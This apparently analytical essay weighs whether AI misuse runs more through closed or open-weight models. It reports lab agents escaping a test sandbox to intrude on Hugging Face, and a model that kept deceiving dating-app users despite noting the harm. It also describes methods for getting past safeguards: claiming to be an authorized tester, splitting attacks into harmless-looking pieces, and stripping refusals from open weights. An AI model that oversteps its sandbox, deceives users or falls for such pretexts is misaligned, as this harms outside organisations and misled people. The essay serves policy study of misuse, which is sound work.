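These incidents do not support the breach reading, in which thieves and intruders get something out of a closed lab and misuse it. The only intruders here were the lab's own models. The agents did copy some private data and credentials to places where a criminal could have found them. If someone had used those to steal from Hugging Face's customers, that would have been misuse after a breach, but there is no known case of this.

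The escapes do not support the tool reading either, because misuse requires a person who means to do harm. But an escape is easy to mistake for misuse. When Hugging Face first described the attack, it guessed that somebody had used either a hosted model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight model without safeguards, so a researcher who logged the case that week would have recorded it as a crime.

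The escapes do count under the total-harm reading. A defender of open models can fairly reply that OpenAI's intent should not matter to Hugging Face, which would have had to rebuild the same servers if a gang had broken in. That is a strong argument for making OpenAI pay for the damage, and the Alabama attorney general has already subpoenaed the company.

Intent still affects how much harm follows from a break-in. The agents had four private repositories and keys to Hugging Face's internal systems, and used them to look for information about a test. A criminal gang with the same access might have demanded a ransom, sold the data or planted malicious code in models that others download. One such attack could do more damage than all the known escapes.

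The total-harm reading also requires that keeping the weights closed contributed to the accidents, and it is hard to see how it did. OpenAI had a capable model, impossible tasks, an insecure sandbox and nobody watching closely. None of these depends on keeping the weights private. During the test, OpenAI was in much the same position as a person running an open-weight model, because it had the weights and had switched off the safeguards that its customers get. When OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT, the model's tendency to attack outside systems fell more than 100-fold in some cases.

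In July, a careless hobbyist with an open-weight model could not have caused an attack as large as the one on Hugging Face. That attack took hundreds of agents, a model stronger than any the public could download, and in some runs far more computing power than OpenAI sells customers for a single task. A careless company with its own data center could match the scale, and OpenAI expects open models to reach comparable ability soon.

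The Anthropic cases required much less capability. Claude got in through weak passwords and other basic security failures, so a weaker model could have done much the same. The same kind of accident could happen today if someone downloaded a capable open-weight model, removed its refusals and gave it a hacking exercise on a machine that was accidentally connected to the internet.

If a downloaded model has caused a similar accident, we might not know. Anthropic found its cases by reviewing its records, after the victims had missed them. OpenAI linked itself to the Hugging Face attack after its investigators found stolen Hugging Face credentials in an outside storage account that the agents had used. Both companies then published their findings, although a bill introduced in Congress that July would exempt structured testing from the reporting duty it creates, according to *OpenAI Models Hack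 Hugging Face*. A careless person with a downloaded model may keep no records and has good reason to stay quiet about an accident. Most known accidents come from closed labs partly because those labs can look for them.

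## How much misuse runs through the labs' ordinary services?

People have used their accounts on Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok for extortion, espionage and propaganda, and to make sexual pictures of strangers, without having to break into the companies that run these models. Such cases are the main evidence for the tool reading, which holds that people carry out most misuse with closed models. They show that this misuse is common and sometimes enormous, but they can't show that it outweighs misuse of open-weight models, because each company sees only its own service.

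The closest thing to a count is Anthropic's analysis of 832 accounts it banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), 67.3% of the accounts, or about 560, were used to write malware and other attack tools. The number of attacks could be much higher or lower than the number of accounts, since a hacker can attack dozens of companies using a single account, while one propagandist in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts.

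Many of these users lied to get their accounts. Anthropic and OpenAI do not offer their services in Russia or China, so users there often hid their location with a VPN, a service that routes traffic through another country. Once they had accounts, they could use the same models as any other customer.

### Extortion with a programming tool

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) described a criminal who had used Claude Code against at least 17 organizations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The criminal claimed to be an authorized security tester in an instruction file that Claude Code reads at the start of every session. Claude then scanned thousands of remote-access gateways to find weak ones, helped the criminal break in, collected passwords and disguised malware as Microsoft programs.

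Claude also went through the victims' stolen financial records to work out how much they could pay, and wrote ransom notes that quoted figures from those records. The notes demanded between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin. Ransomware gangs usually lock their victims' files, but this criminal threatened to publish the data instead.

Anthropic says that Claude made both strategic and technical decisions, but doesn't say what percentage of the work Claude did or how many victims paid. Its staff found the operation through what they call ad hoc threat hunting, which means they looked for suspicious activity without an alarm. The automatic checks had therefore missed at least a month of extortion. Staff also found, through the same kind of search, a Chinese hacker who had used Claude during a nine-month campaign against Vietnamese telephone companies and government databases.

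### The espionage case of November 2025

Three months later, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code against about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful break-ins.

The group's operators told Claude that they worked for security companies and were testing their clients' defenses. Their software also split each attack into small jobs that looked harmless on their own, such as checking whether a password worked. These tactics got past Claude's training to refuse harmful requests, and the campaign continued until its sustained activity triggered Anthropic's detection in mid-September. Anthropic does not say when the campaign began, so outsiders can't tell how long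 it went unnoticed.

Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, based on the pace and volume of requests, which at times reached several operations a second. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, writing an attack and using it, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the break-in. People still chose the targets and decided what to steal. Some of Claude's work was worthless, because it reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as secret.

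Several security researchers did not believe the report. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes Daniel Card, who called it "a marketing stunt", and reports Kevin Beaumont's complaint that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, which are traces such as network addresses and file names that other companies can look for in their own systems. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* reports that Dan Tentler, the founder of Phobos Group, told Ars Technica he refused to believe attackers could make the models "jump through hoops that nobody else can".

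The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* reports that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, went further and told a US senator he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", meaning companies that want rules written to suit them. Meta was publishing open-weight models at the time, so LeCun also had a stake in the dispute. Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* cites less hostile experts who still questioned how independently the model had worked.

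Tentler's objection is less convincing now. The August extortionist had also used the simple trick of pretending to be a security tester, and by late 2026 OpenAI's best model was taking over a hardened practice network with no human help. Beaumont's objection is stronger, because without the traces outsiders had to take Anthropic's word for the number of victims, who the attackers were and how much of the work Claude did.

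### Hacking cases from 2026

Anthropic's September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), answers some of that criticism by listing indicators for many of its cases. Its Russian espionage case also has some outside support. Anthropic links the operators to Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western governments connect to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The operators took over hotel Wi-Fi systems and sent guests to pages carrying malware, a method Microsoft's researchers had described in July.

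| Case | Organizations targeted | Known results | Work done by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion, August 2025 | At least 17 | Stolen medical, financial and defense records | No figure |
| Chinese espionage, November 2025 | About 30 | "A handful" of break-ins | 80–90% of tactical work |
| Russian espionage, 2026 | More than 20 | Email from at least eight organizations; over 300,000 identity records | No figure; used at every stage |
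| Chinese group in Changsha, 2026 | About 50 | Data from an education company and a government agency; access to a retailer | No figure |
| Affiliate of the ShinyHunters gang, 2026 | One software company, to reach its customers | Data of roughly 200 customers | "Nearly all" |

Spies have to rewrite their malware once security products can detect it, which used to slow them down. The Russian group automated this work with AI agents, which tested its tools against security products and kept changing the code of any that were detected until nothing flagged them.

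Two members of the Changsha group were undergraduates. The group's agents worked around the clock, taking apart the software of network equipment, guessing where flaws might be, writing attacks and testing them on copies in a lab. In one month they produced more than a dozen possible zero-days. Anthropic called them "possible" because not all were confirmed, but a few students would have struggled to examine that much code by hand.

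Some of this hacking ran on other people's accounts. Some ShinyHunters affiliates switched to keys they had stolen from Anthropic's customers, and a French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. Anthropic warns that it chose its cases because they were notable or new, so they are a poor guide to what a typical abuser does.

OpenAI and Google have described more modest help with hacking. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that Russian-speaking criminals had used ChatGPT while developing malware. The model refused their openly malicious requests, so they asked for harmless-looking pieces of code and assembled them themselves. A month later, Google described PROMPTFLUX, an experimental program designed to have Gemini rewrite its code so that antivirus software would not recognize it. Google judged that the program could not yet break into anyone's network. Google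 also described a China-linked hacker who got around Gemini's refusals by claiming to be in a hacking contest.

Users repeatedly get past the safeguards by splitting up the work. In one Iranian case from 2026, Claude refused nine out of ten direct requests that were plainly malicious, but did worse when the user spread the same project over many small sessions. Each request on its own often looks like ordinary programming, so a filter that judges one request at a time can miss the project. To catch it, the company has to keep records of requests and connect them across sessions and accounts.

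### Propaganda that few people read

On October 8, 2026, OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts behind a Russian and an Iranian influence campaign. The Russian operators ran the Social Research Center, which claimed to study Indian communities in Latin America but mainly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation there. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the center hired local people who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. These employees wrote much of the center's published research themselves. The operators used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents, and some of their stories spread widely enough that officials denied them.

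The Iranians invented seven Western journalists and published nearly 100 articles under their names in about a dozen outlets, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). Their AI-generated social media comments seem to have drawn little attention. Across the campaigns it examined, OpenAI found that stories placed in established outlets reached more people than posts by fake accounts, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

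The operators also had ChatGPT write progress reports in which they boasted to their superiors of press coverage and a reply from a member of the European Parliament. They had a motive to exaggerate, so these boasts are weak evidence of reach. But the reports helped OpenAI trace campaigns that nobody had publicly tied to Russia before.

OpenAI and Anthropic rate the reach of influence campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which runs from Category One, for content that stays within one community on one platform, to Category Six, for campaigns that prompt a government response or create a risk of violence. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) puts one campaign at the low end of Category Three. The campaign's operators used ChatGPT to promote the International Burke Institute, a supposed think tank in Israel whose website ranked countries by "sovereignty" and flattered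 Russia. Most of the posts got few views, though related Telegram channels had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

ChatGPT contributed little to the website itself. OpenAI checked 36 articles that the institute attributed to experts and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* that the institute denied the accusation and that one of its listed authors had not known it was using her name.

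Anthropic's September report describes nine influence operations and rates eight of them, with one in Category One, three in Category Two, three in Category Three and one in Category Four. A French advertising company used Claude to help fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages, and almost nobody read them. The Category Four case was a Russian operation in the Central African Republic. It reached people because a local radio station, reportedly founded and funded by Russia's Wagner Group, broadcast its material every day. The station would have had listeners without Claude, which mostly saved the operator time and staff.

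Other operations used several models at once. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese user who asked ChatGPT in October 2025 to plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user later asked it to edit a progress report, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. According to Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026), the user's reports mentioned AI models running on local machines and plans for a large operation relying partly on Chinese open-weight models.

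ChatGPT refused the central request in this case, and other tools apparently did the work. A researcher tallying cases from company reports would probably still count it as misuse of a closed model, which would overstate the support for the tool reading.

### Romance for sale

Fraud reports can involve many more victims. A Chinese app company used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to pose as most of the people on them. During two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic counted over 4,700 fake personas talking to at least 25,000 people. The personas sent about 2.36 million messages, or nearly 100 per person. Users paid to keep chatting, and the apps told them that everyone they met was human.

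About a quarter of the profiles belonged to real people. The company paid them to make video calls and follow customers on social media, which Claude couldn't do. Another AI company's model suggested replies for these workers to send. In a few conversations, Claude noted in its written reasoning that the deception could hurt someone, for instance when a user mentioned a serious illness, but stayed in character.

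A filter would have had trouble catching this even if Claude had been more cautious, because the company's instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-playing app, and the payments and the false promise of human companionship were not visible in any single conversation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a similar use of ChatGPT in a romance scam run from Cambodia. With a chatbot, a scammer who once had to type every message can keep thousands of conversations going.

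### Sexualized images from Grok

The largest known case, by number of items produced, took hardly any skill. In late December 2025, the social network X added a button that let users edit any picture on the site with Grok, the AI model of its parent company xAI. Users began telling Grok to edit other people's photos to show women in bikinis or even less clothing. Some of the edited pictures showed children, and Grok often posted the results publicly, directly under the original photo.

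The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok posted over 11 days. It estimated that about 3 million were sexualized, roughly 190 a minute, and that about 23,000 of those appeared to show children. The New York Times did a narrower count over nine days and estimated that at least 1.8 million of 4.4 million images were sexualized pictures of women.

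Neither figure is a count of victims. The campaign group's count included images of people in swimwear and underwear. The group did not look at users' requests, so it could not tell which images started from a photo of a real person and which were generated from scratch. The same woman might also appear in hundreds of images. Even if only a tenth of the 3 million images showed a real person who had not consented, that would be 300,000 images in 11 days.

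On January 9, 2026, X limited Grok's image generation in public replies to paying subscribers, but the Grok app still offered it for free. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok that weekend. Regulators in Britain and the European Union opened investigations, as did California's attorney general. On January 14, X said it had stopped Grok's account on X from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothes, including for subscribers. When Reuters reporters tested Grok after that, it still made sexualized pictures of their colleagues, even when the reporters said the colleagues had not consented.

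Most users got these pictures by asking Grok for them, and the tool worked as xAI had built it. Nobody stole the model, guessed a password or got into a restricted system, so this was not a security failure, and even perfect protection of Grok's weights would not have prevented any of the pictures. xAI had already marketed a "spicy" mode for adult material when it gave millions of people a tool for altering strangers' photos without an effective rule against undressing them. A filter on requests to undress real people would have prevented many of the pictures, and xAI could have installed one before launch.

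A closed developer's control over its service therefore limits misuse only to the extent that the developer is willing to use it. People could already make such pictures with open image models, but they had to find and set up the software or pay for a specialized app. X put the tool next to the photo and showed the result to the victim's followers.

Grok is also the strongest single case for the tool reading, at least if misuse is measured by the number of images, because its three million pictures would far outnumber the hacking cases in the companies' reports. Counting incidents instead would give Grok the same weight as a Kenyan user who generated batches of 50 political tweets that reached almost nobody.

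### How long it took to notice

| Case | How it came to light | How long it had gone on |
|---|---|---|
| North Korean malware group, October 2024 | Anthropic's automatic check on new accounts | The accounts had sent no requests |
| Extortion, 2025 | Staff searching for suspicious activity | At least a month |
| Hacking in Vietnam, 2025 | Staff searching for suspicious activity | A nine-month campaign |
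| Chinese espionage, 2025 | Sustained activity triggered detection | Not published |
| Grok images, 2025–26 | Anyone on X could see them | Days before the outcry, 16 before the broader block |

The North Korean case went best for the defenders. The group used network addresses that security companies had already linked to it. Anthropic banned two of the group's four new accounts at once, and the group abandoned the others. It still infected more than 140 victims elsewhere, so the ban did more to keep the group from misusing Claude than to protect the public.

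The companies often rely on one another and on outsiders for tips about misuse. Anthropic found the Kenyan tweets after a tip from OpenAI, and the radio operation after one from researchers who track the Wagner Group. *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that AI labs should report threats as routinely as social media companies do, partly so that other companies can act on them. Finding the abuse of Grok, by contrast, took no investigation, and the delay came from deciding what to do about it.

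A company can close accounts within minutes of noticing misuse, but mapping the rest of an operation takes longer. The response to the November 2025 case took ten days. Anthropic also warned victims of the ShinyHunters thefts, which gave them a chance to change their passwords before anyone used the stolen ones again.

Filters can limit the harm even when a banned person comes back. In 2026, a researcher in a country that Anthropic does not serve spent weeks using Claude to plan work on bird flu viruses adapted to mammals. Such work might help predict a pandemic or cause one. Filters on Anthropic's stronger models blocked the requests, so the researcher had to use two of its weakest models. Anthropic estimates that these gave mostly clerical help.

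Others found ways around Anthropic's restrictions. In May 2026, the company banned a platform that gave virologists, some of them at military institutes, disguised access to Claude. Its operator was back within days and changed the software so that a more permissive model handled any request Claude would refuse. Claude wrote much of the code for this change because the operator described it as a fix for excessive refusals. A team in Yemen that had used Claude Code to write rocket guidance software also lost its accounts, but it had already built simulation tools that work without Claude.

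## What misuse has been traced to open-weight models?

Investigators have no hosted service's logs for open-weight models, so they learn about misuse from images, malware, forum posts and badly secured servers. This evidence shows that open models are the main tool for making AI images of child sexual abuse, but it connects them to only a few cyberattacks.

### Why the safeguards come off

Someone running a downloaded model can leave off its filters. The model's tendency to refuse harmful requests is part of the weights, so removing it takes more work, but users can train it away or edit out the internal patterns that cause it.

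Researchers have tried to make refusals harder to remove, with little success. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues) found that training on fewer than 100 examples can undo such defenses. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that even the best defenses lasted only several hundred steps of hostile training in outside tests. A defense that lasted thousands of steps might still take an attacker only minutes and tens of dollars to overcome.

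Leaving dangerous material out of the training data works better, at least for biology. An attacker can extract little about dangerous viruses from a model that never learned much about them, though the model can still answer questions about a textbook that someone gives it. It is less clear that this could work for hacking, which requires many of the same skills as ordinary programming.

Developers can recall only closed models. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its closed model GPT-4o after testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have withdrawn gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model downloaded more than 3 million times a month, according to Casper and colleagues. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Z.ai acknowledged this loss of control before publishing GLM-5.3.

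Altered versions of open-weight models can appear quickly. Alibaba published the weights of Qwen3.8-27B on August 14, 2026, and the next day somebody uploaded a version altered so that it doesn't refuse requests. By August 17, people had downloaded the altered version 4,285 times, according to the software company Engenious.

### Counting the altered models

Hugging Face hosts about 7,000 models deliberately tuned to lack safeguards, according to a common estimate from a November 2025 talk by Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher at MIT. Casper (2025) explains in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* that he searched the site for "uncensored" and for "abliterated", a hobbyist term for models with their refusals edited out.

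Anyone can repeat that search, but it is a rough measure. It misses altered models with other names, and it counts a model again each time somebody uploads a copy.

In *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), the security company 10a Labs did a more careful count of models uploaded between January 2024 and early March 2026. It searched for more than 50 terms, some in Chinese or Japanese, and went through everything that 15 prolific uploaders had published. It then used GPT-5 to sort the 17,727 results and remove the irrelevant ones.

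This left 12,360 uploads, of which only 3,471 were original altered models. Most of the others were compressed copies that run on cheaper computers. If Casper's 7,000 had the same proportion of originals, they would include about 2,000 distinct models. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) used a different method, tracing how models were derived from one another and from harmful training datasets, and found more than 11,000 uncensored models.

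Copies make altered models hard to remove. The originals had an average of 2.4 compressed copies each, often under other people's accounts or on other sites. One uploader responsible for 936 copies has since disappeared from Hugging Face, but other people may still host copies of the same models.

Altering a model has also become easier. A free tool released in late 2025 reduced the job to a single command, and the number of new altered models rose from about 89 a month to about 338. WYSU (2026), an American public radio station, reported in May that models that don't refuse requests had recently become more accessible and popular.

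These figures don't count crimes, and uncensored models have legitimate uses. A novelist might want one to write a murder scene, and a security analyst might need one to examine malware. 10a Labs found 1,643 programs on GitHub that used or recommended uncensored models, and classified 411 (25%) as explicitly malicious. The rest could serve either legitimate or harmful purposes. The company did not measure how many people had used the malicious programs or whether the programs had harmed anyone.

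### Images of child sexual abuse

The clearest evidence of harm from open models comes from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child sexual abuse imagery online and works to have it removed. Its *Harm without limits* (2026) calls open-source systems "the tool of choice" for offenders who make such images with AI. The models run on an offender's own computer, accept any request and have no moderator.

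The charity's analysts have seen offenders on dark-web forums warn each other not to use hosted models such as xAI's Grok Imagine, because the operator might keep records that could identify them. Some forums ban members who try to use such models. In December 2025 the analysts found 202 custom models on a single forum, including some made to reproduce the faces of known abuse victims and child actors.

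Offenders on these forums could have tried to get around a hosted model's filters, but many were afraid of getting caught. Monitoring therefore seems to deter them, and open models let them avoid it. This suggests that some offenders would make fewer images if they had only hosted models, which is better evidence that openness adds to harm than a count of images would be.

The forums do not represent all offenders, because their members care a great deal about anonymity. A careless offender might use whatever app is easiest. The charity has also found AI abuse images on chatbot websites that anyone can visit. Casper and colleagues also describe altered open image models as the most common tool for making this material, but they cite the charity's earlier work, so their statement is only partly independent support.

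The Internet Watch Foundation's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) reports that in 2025 the charity's analysts assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as realistic child sexual abuse, 14% more than in 2024. The number of videos rose from 13 to 3,443, and 65% of the 2025 videos were in the most extreme legal category. If the overall totals include all the videos, the number of still images fell by about a third.

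That fall probably does not mean that offenders made fewer pictures. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* says its figures depend partly on where analysts look and what the public reports. It also says that open-source video models became much more widely available in 2025, which may explain many of the new videos. The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026) instead counts reports containing realistic AI abuse imagery, which rose from 193 to 491.

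All these figures are minimums, because offenders keep much of the material on their own devices or share it over encrypted networks. The charity's total therefore can't be compared directly with the estimated 23,000 sexualized images of apparent children that Grok posted publicly on X.

Less is known about "nudify" apps, which turn a photo of a clothed person into a fake nude. No published study seems to have identified the models these apps use. Many operators probably use open models, since a closed developer could cut off an app that broke its rules, but customers usually can't check.

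The evidence is better for models that anyone can download to make fake pictures of a particular person. In *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Will Hawkins and two colleagues at the University of Oxford counted nearly 35,000 such models, most of them adapted from open image models. People had downloaded them almost 15 million times, and 96% of the models depicted women. One download might lead to no pictures or to thousands, and not all would be sexual, so the download count is also a poor measure of the number of victims.

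### Cyberattacks

In July 2025 Ukraine's cyber emergency team, CERT-UA, found malware called LameHug that used an open-weight model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, to generate computer commands. LameHug sent the model written descriptions of tasks, then ran the commands it returned to collect information from the victim's machine. Hackers had sent the malware to senior government offices from a compromised email account, and some versions were disguised as an AI image generator.

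Investigators could identify the model because its name was in the malware's code, as The Hacker News (2025) reports. The security company Splunk also analyzed the code and described how it used Hugging Face's service. CERT-UA linked the malware to APT28 with "moderate" confidence, according to Security Affairs' *LameHug*. Western governments say APT28 belongs to Russian military intelligence.

LameHug called a copy of the model on a hosted service, not one on the hackers' or victims' computers, so the service's operator could have logged the requests and blocked the accounts. The model also contributed little, because the hackers had written the task descriptions in advance and could have put ordinary commands in the malware instead.

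A month later, the Slovak security company ESET announced that it had discovered PromptLock, which it called the first known AI-powered ransomware. ESET found it on VirusTotal, a site where people upload suspicious files for analysis. Its code used OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b to write scripts for copying and encrypting a victim's files.

PromptLock turned out to be a research prototype from New York University. The researchers had uploaded it to VirusTotal while testing it, and it had no known victims. It showed that an open model could run such an attack, but counting it as a crime is a mistake.

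It is unclear whether the July 2026 attack on Taiwan's government involved an open-weight model. Over four days, AI agents got into 85 government accounts, copied more than 2,500 personnel records and scanned the nuclear safety agency for weaknesses. They also reached at least seven energy companies.

CNN's *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* (2026) calls the Taiwan attack the first known fully autonomous attack on government agencies. In *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign*, Blanchard and Satter (2026) report that Taiwan's digital ministry described a mixture of manual work and AI agents. They also quote security researcher Cris Thomas, who pointed out that a capable person still had to choose the targets and set the goals. The attackers appear to have been Chinese speakers, but nobody has publicly linked them to a state.

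Most of the details come from Dream, an Israeli security company that recovered 1,395 of the agents' files. *Autonomous AI agents hit Asian government in four-day breach* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Dream found the attackers had used "public AI models and open-source agent software". The ministry named OpenClaw, a free program that lets an AI model operate a computer, as one of the agents. OpenClaw works with both closed and open models. "Public" could also describe any model that people can pay to use, including closed ones.

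Dream also found that the attackers got past the models' safeguards by claiming to be authorized security testers. They would have had little reason to do this with a model whose refusals they had removed, so they were probably using either a closed model or an unaltered open one. Because the model has not been identified, this attack should not count as misuse of open weights.

*BOSSAI*, published in November by the security company Acronis, describes the best-documented case of 2026. Acronis found that one person in Taiwan had used 12 AI agents to target hundreds of organizations in 11 countries and had stolen medical and other personal data. Confirmed victims included universities and emergency services. Acronis could identify the models used because the whole operation was exposed for inspection.

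The attacker had first tried commercial models, which helped build the system but repeatedly refused to look for weaknesses or break in. Some responded with requests for proof that the work was legal. Chinese open models with their safeguards still in place refused too. The attacker then switched to altered open models on local machines, which worked less well. They made many mistakes and skipped a Honduran military base because they classified it as outside their task.

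This case is good evidence for both sides of the debate. The closed models' safeguards forced the attacker to use weaker tools, but the altered open models allowed the attacks to continue. A tally that assigned the case to a single model would hide that commercial models had helped build the system.

### Chatbots sold to criminals

Since 2023, sellers on criminal forums have offered chatbots that supposedly answer anything. The seller of one, WormGPT, said it used GPT-J, an open-weight model. Other people later reused the name for unrelated products. In 2025 the security company Cato Networks examined two chatbots sold as WormGPT and got them to reveal their hidden instructions. One used xAI's Grok, a closed model, and the other used Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral.

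Xanthorox is a clearer example of false advertising. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (De Gregorio, 2025) describes it as a model built for hacking that runs on private infrastructure, as its seller did. In February 2026, Google's security researchers reported that it relied on several commercial AI products, including Google's own Gemini. A seller has good reason to hide this, because customers who want privacy might not pay for a chatbot that sends their requests to Google.

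Xanthorox partly involved misuse of a closed model, but a researcher who believed its advertisement would count it as misuse of an open or homemade one. It is also easy to mistake misuse of an open model for misuse of a closed one, because some hosted services run open models with their refusals removed. For example, a startup called Abliteration AI sells access to an altered GLM-5.3, according to Fame Systems' *Startup Strips Refusal Behavior From AI Models and Profits From It* (2026).

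Venice.ai sells access to GPT and Claude models alongside uncensored open ones. 10a Labs found at least one WormGPT clone among the GitHub projects that use Venice's service or a model Venice commissioned. Knowing that a criminal chatbot used Venice is not enough to tell whether its answers came from an open model or a closed one.

### Where the record is thin

There is strong evidence that open-weight models are the main tool for making AI images of child sexual abuse. There is also fairly strong evidence that they are the main tool for making custom models that imitate a particular person, since this usually requires access to the weights. The evidence that they are the main tool for hacking is much weaker. LameHug and the Acronis case are confirmed uses of open-weight models in real attacks, but two cases cannot show how common such attacks are.

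The evidence is even more limited for fraud and propaganda. A phishing email written by a model on a criminal's laptop looks much like one written by ChatGPT or a person. De Gregorio points out that users of an open model can also switch off its watermarks, the hidden signals that help identify its output. Operators sometimes reveal their tools by accident, as when a Chinese propagandist asked ChatGPT to edit reports that mentioned locally run models. But such accidents are a poor basis for estimating how many other operators use these models.

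The best evidence on terrorism comes from tests. Tech Against Terrorism tested closed and open models and found that altered open models had almost no guardrails, according to the first results, published by the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point. The result shows that these models would answer terrorists' questions, but not that terrorists have used them in an attack.

The record may be thin because criminals often use open models without getting caught, or because they prefer closed models that work better. The Acronis case supports both explanations. The attacker tried commercial models first and got worse results from the altered models, and Acronis could see this only because the attacker had left the system exposed.

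## How dangerous are the newest open-weight models, and has the danger appeared?

The newest open-weight models can write working attacks on web browsers. In April 2026 this skill was so rare that Anthropic withheld a model from general release because of it. At the end of August the Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which has much of the same ability. Some people had warned that a release like this would be a disaster, and in October the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that none had happened. Several independent tests confirm that GLM-5.3 is good at hacking, but the lack of a disaster in the first month or two after its release is weaker evidence than Lambert first thought.

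### How far behind the open models are

Testers measure the lag between open and closed models by giving both the same hacking tasks. They look for a closed model that scored about as well as the best open one, then count the months between the two.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

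The two ends of that range come from different tests. The shorter lag was measured on 70 separate tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or taking apart its code. Eighteen need only a technical background, while eight would normally take someone with more than ten years in security. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier.

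The longer lag comes from a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attack on it takes 32 steps across about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. AISI gives this result less weight because it has only a few such networks. A model may also stall because it loses track of a long plan, even if it is able to do the next step.

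The open models were cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a full-length attempt on a network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model made much less progress. On short tasks that Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both solved every time, the cost per task was $15.17 with Opus and $6.12 with GLM.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) ran its own tests of GLM-5.2 and rated the model's hacking ability as close to that of Opus 4.6, the same result that AISI got on its short tasks.

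In October the research group Epoch AI reported that open-weight models lagged closed ones by a period near the top of AISI's range. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) compared models on an index that combines several hacking tests. GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 (157), released in March, and GPT-5.5 (162), released in April (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

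Much of the difference between the two groups' figures seems to come from which dates they use. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 were six to seven months old in October, when Epoch published its figure. But Z.ai had announced GLM-5.3 in August, so AISI's method would give a lag of four to five months from the same scores. The groups also used different tests and different open models, and Epoch warns that some of its scores rest on only a few tests. So Epoch's figure isn't evidence that open models fell further behind after July.

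Both ways of counting are reasonable. AISI's method measures how long an open model takes to match a new closed one. Epoch's measures how old the best freely available hacking ability is today, so its number grows until someone releases a better open model.

| Open model | Test | Closed model with a similar result | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI's short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
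| GLM-5.2 | AISI's short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI's simulated network | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Epoch's index | Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | 4–5 months at release, 6–7 by October |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Three new AISI networks | Claude Mythos 5 | 4 months at release, 5 when the weights came out |

The last row is the most worrying. In July, AISI did not know whether open models would repeat the large jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in the spring. On December 8, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that one had. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot published in November, did about as well as Mythos 5 on three new networks with stronger defenses than the older ones. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network. AISI concluded that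 open models' lag behind closed ones had "broadly held", but because closed models are improving fast, a steady lag still means that the public gets much stronger hacking tools every few months.

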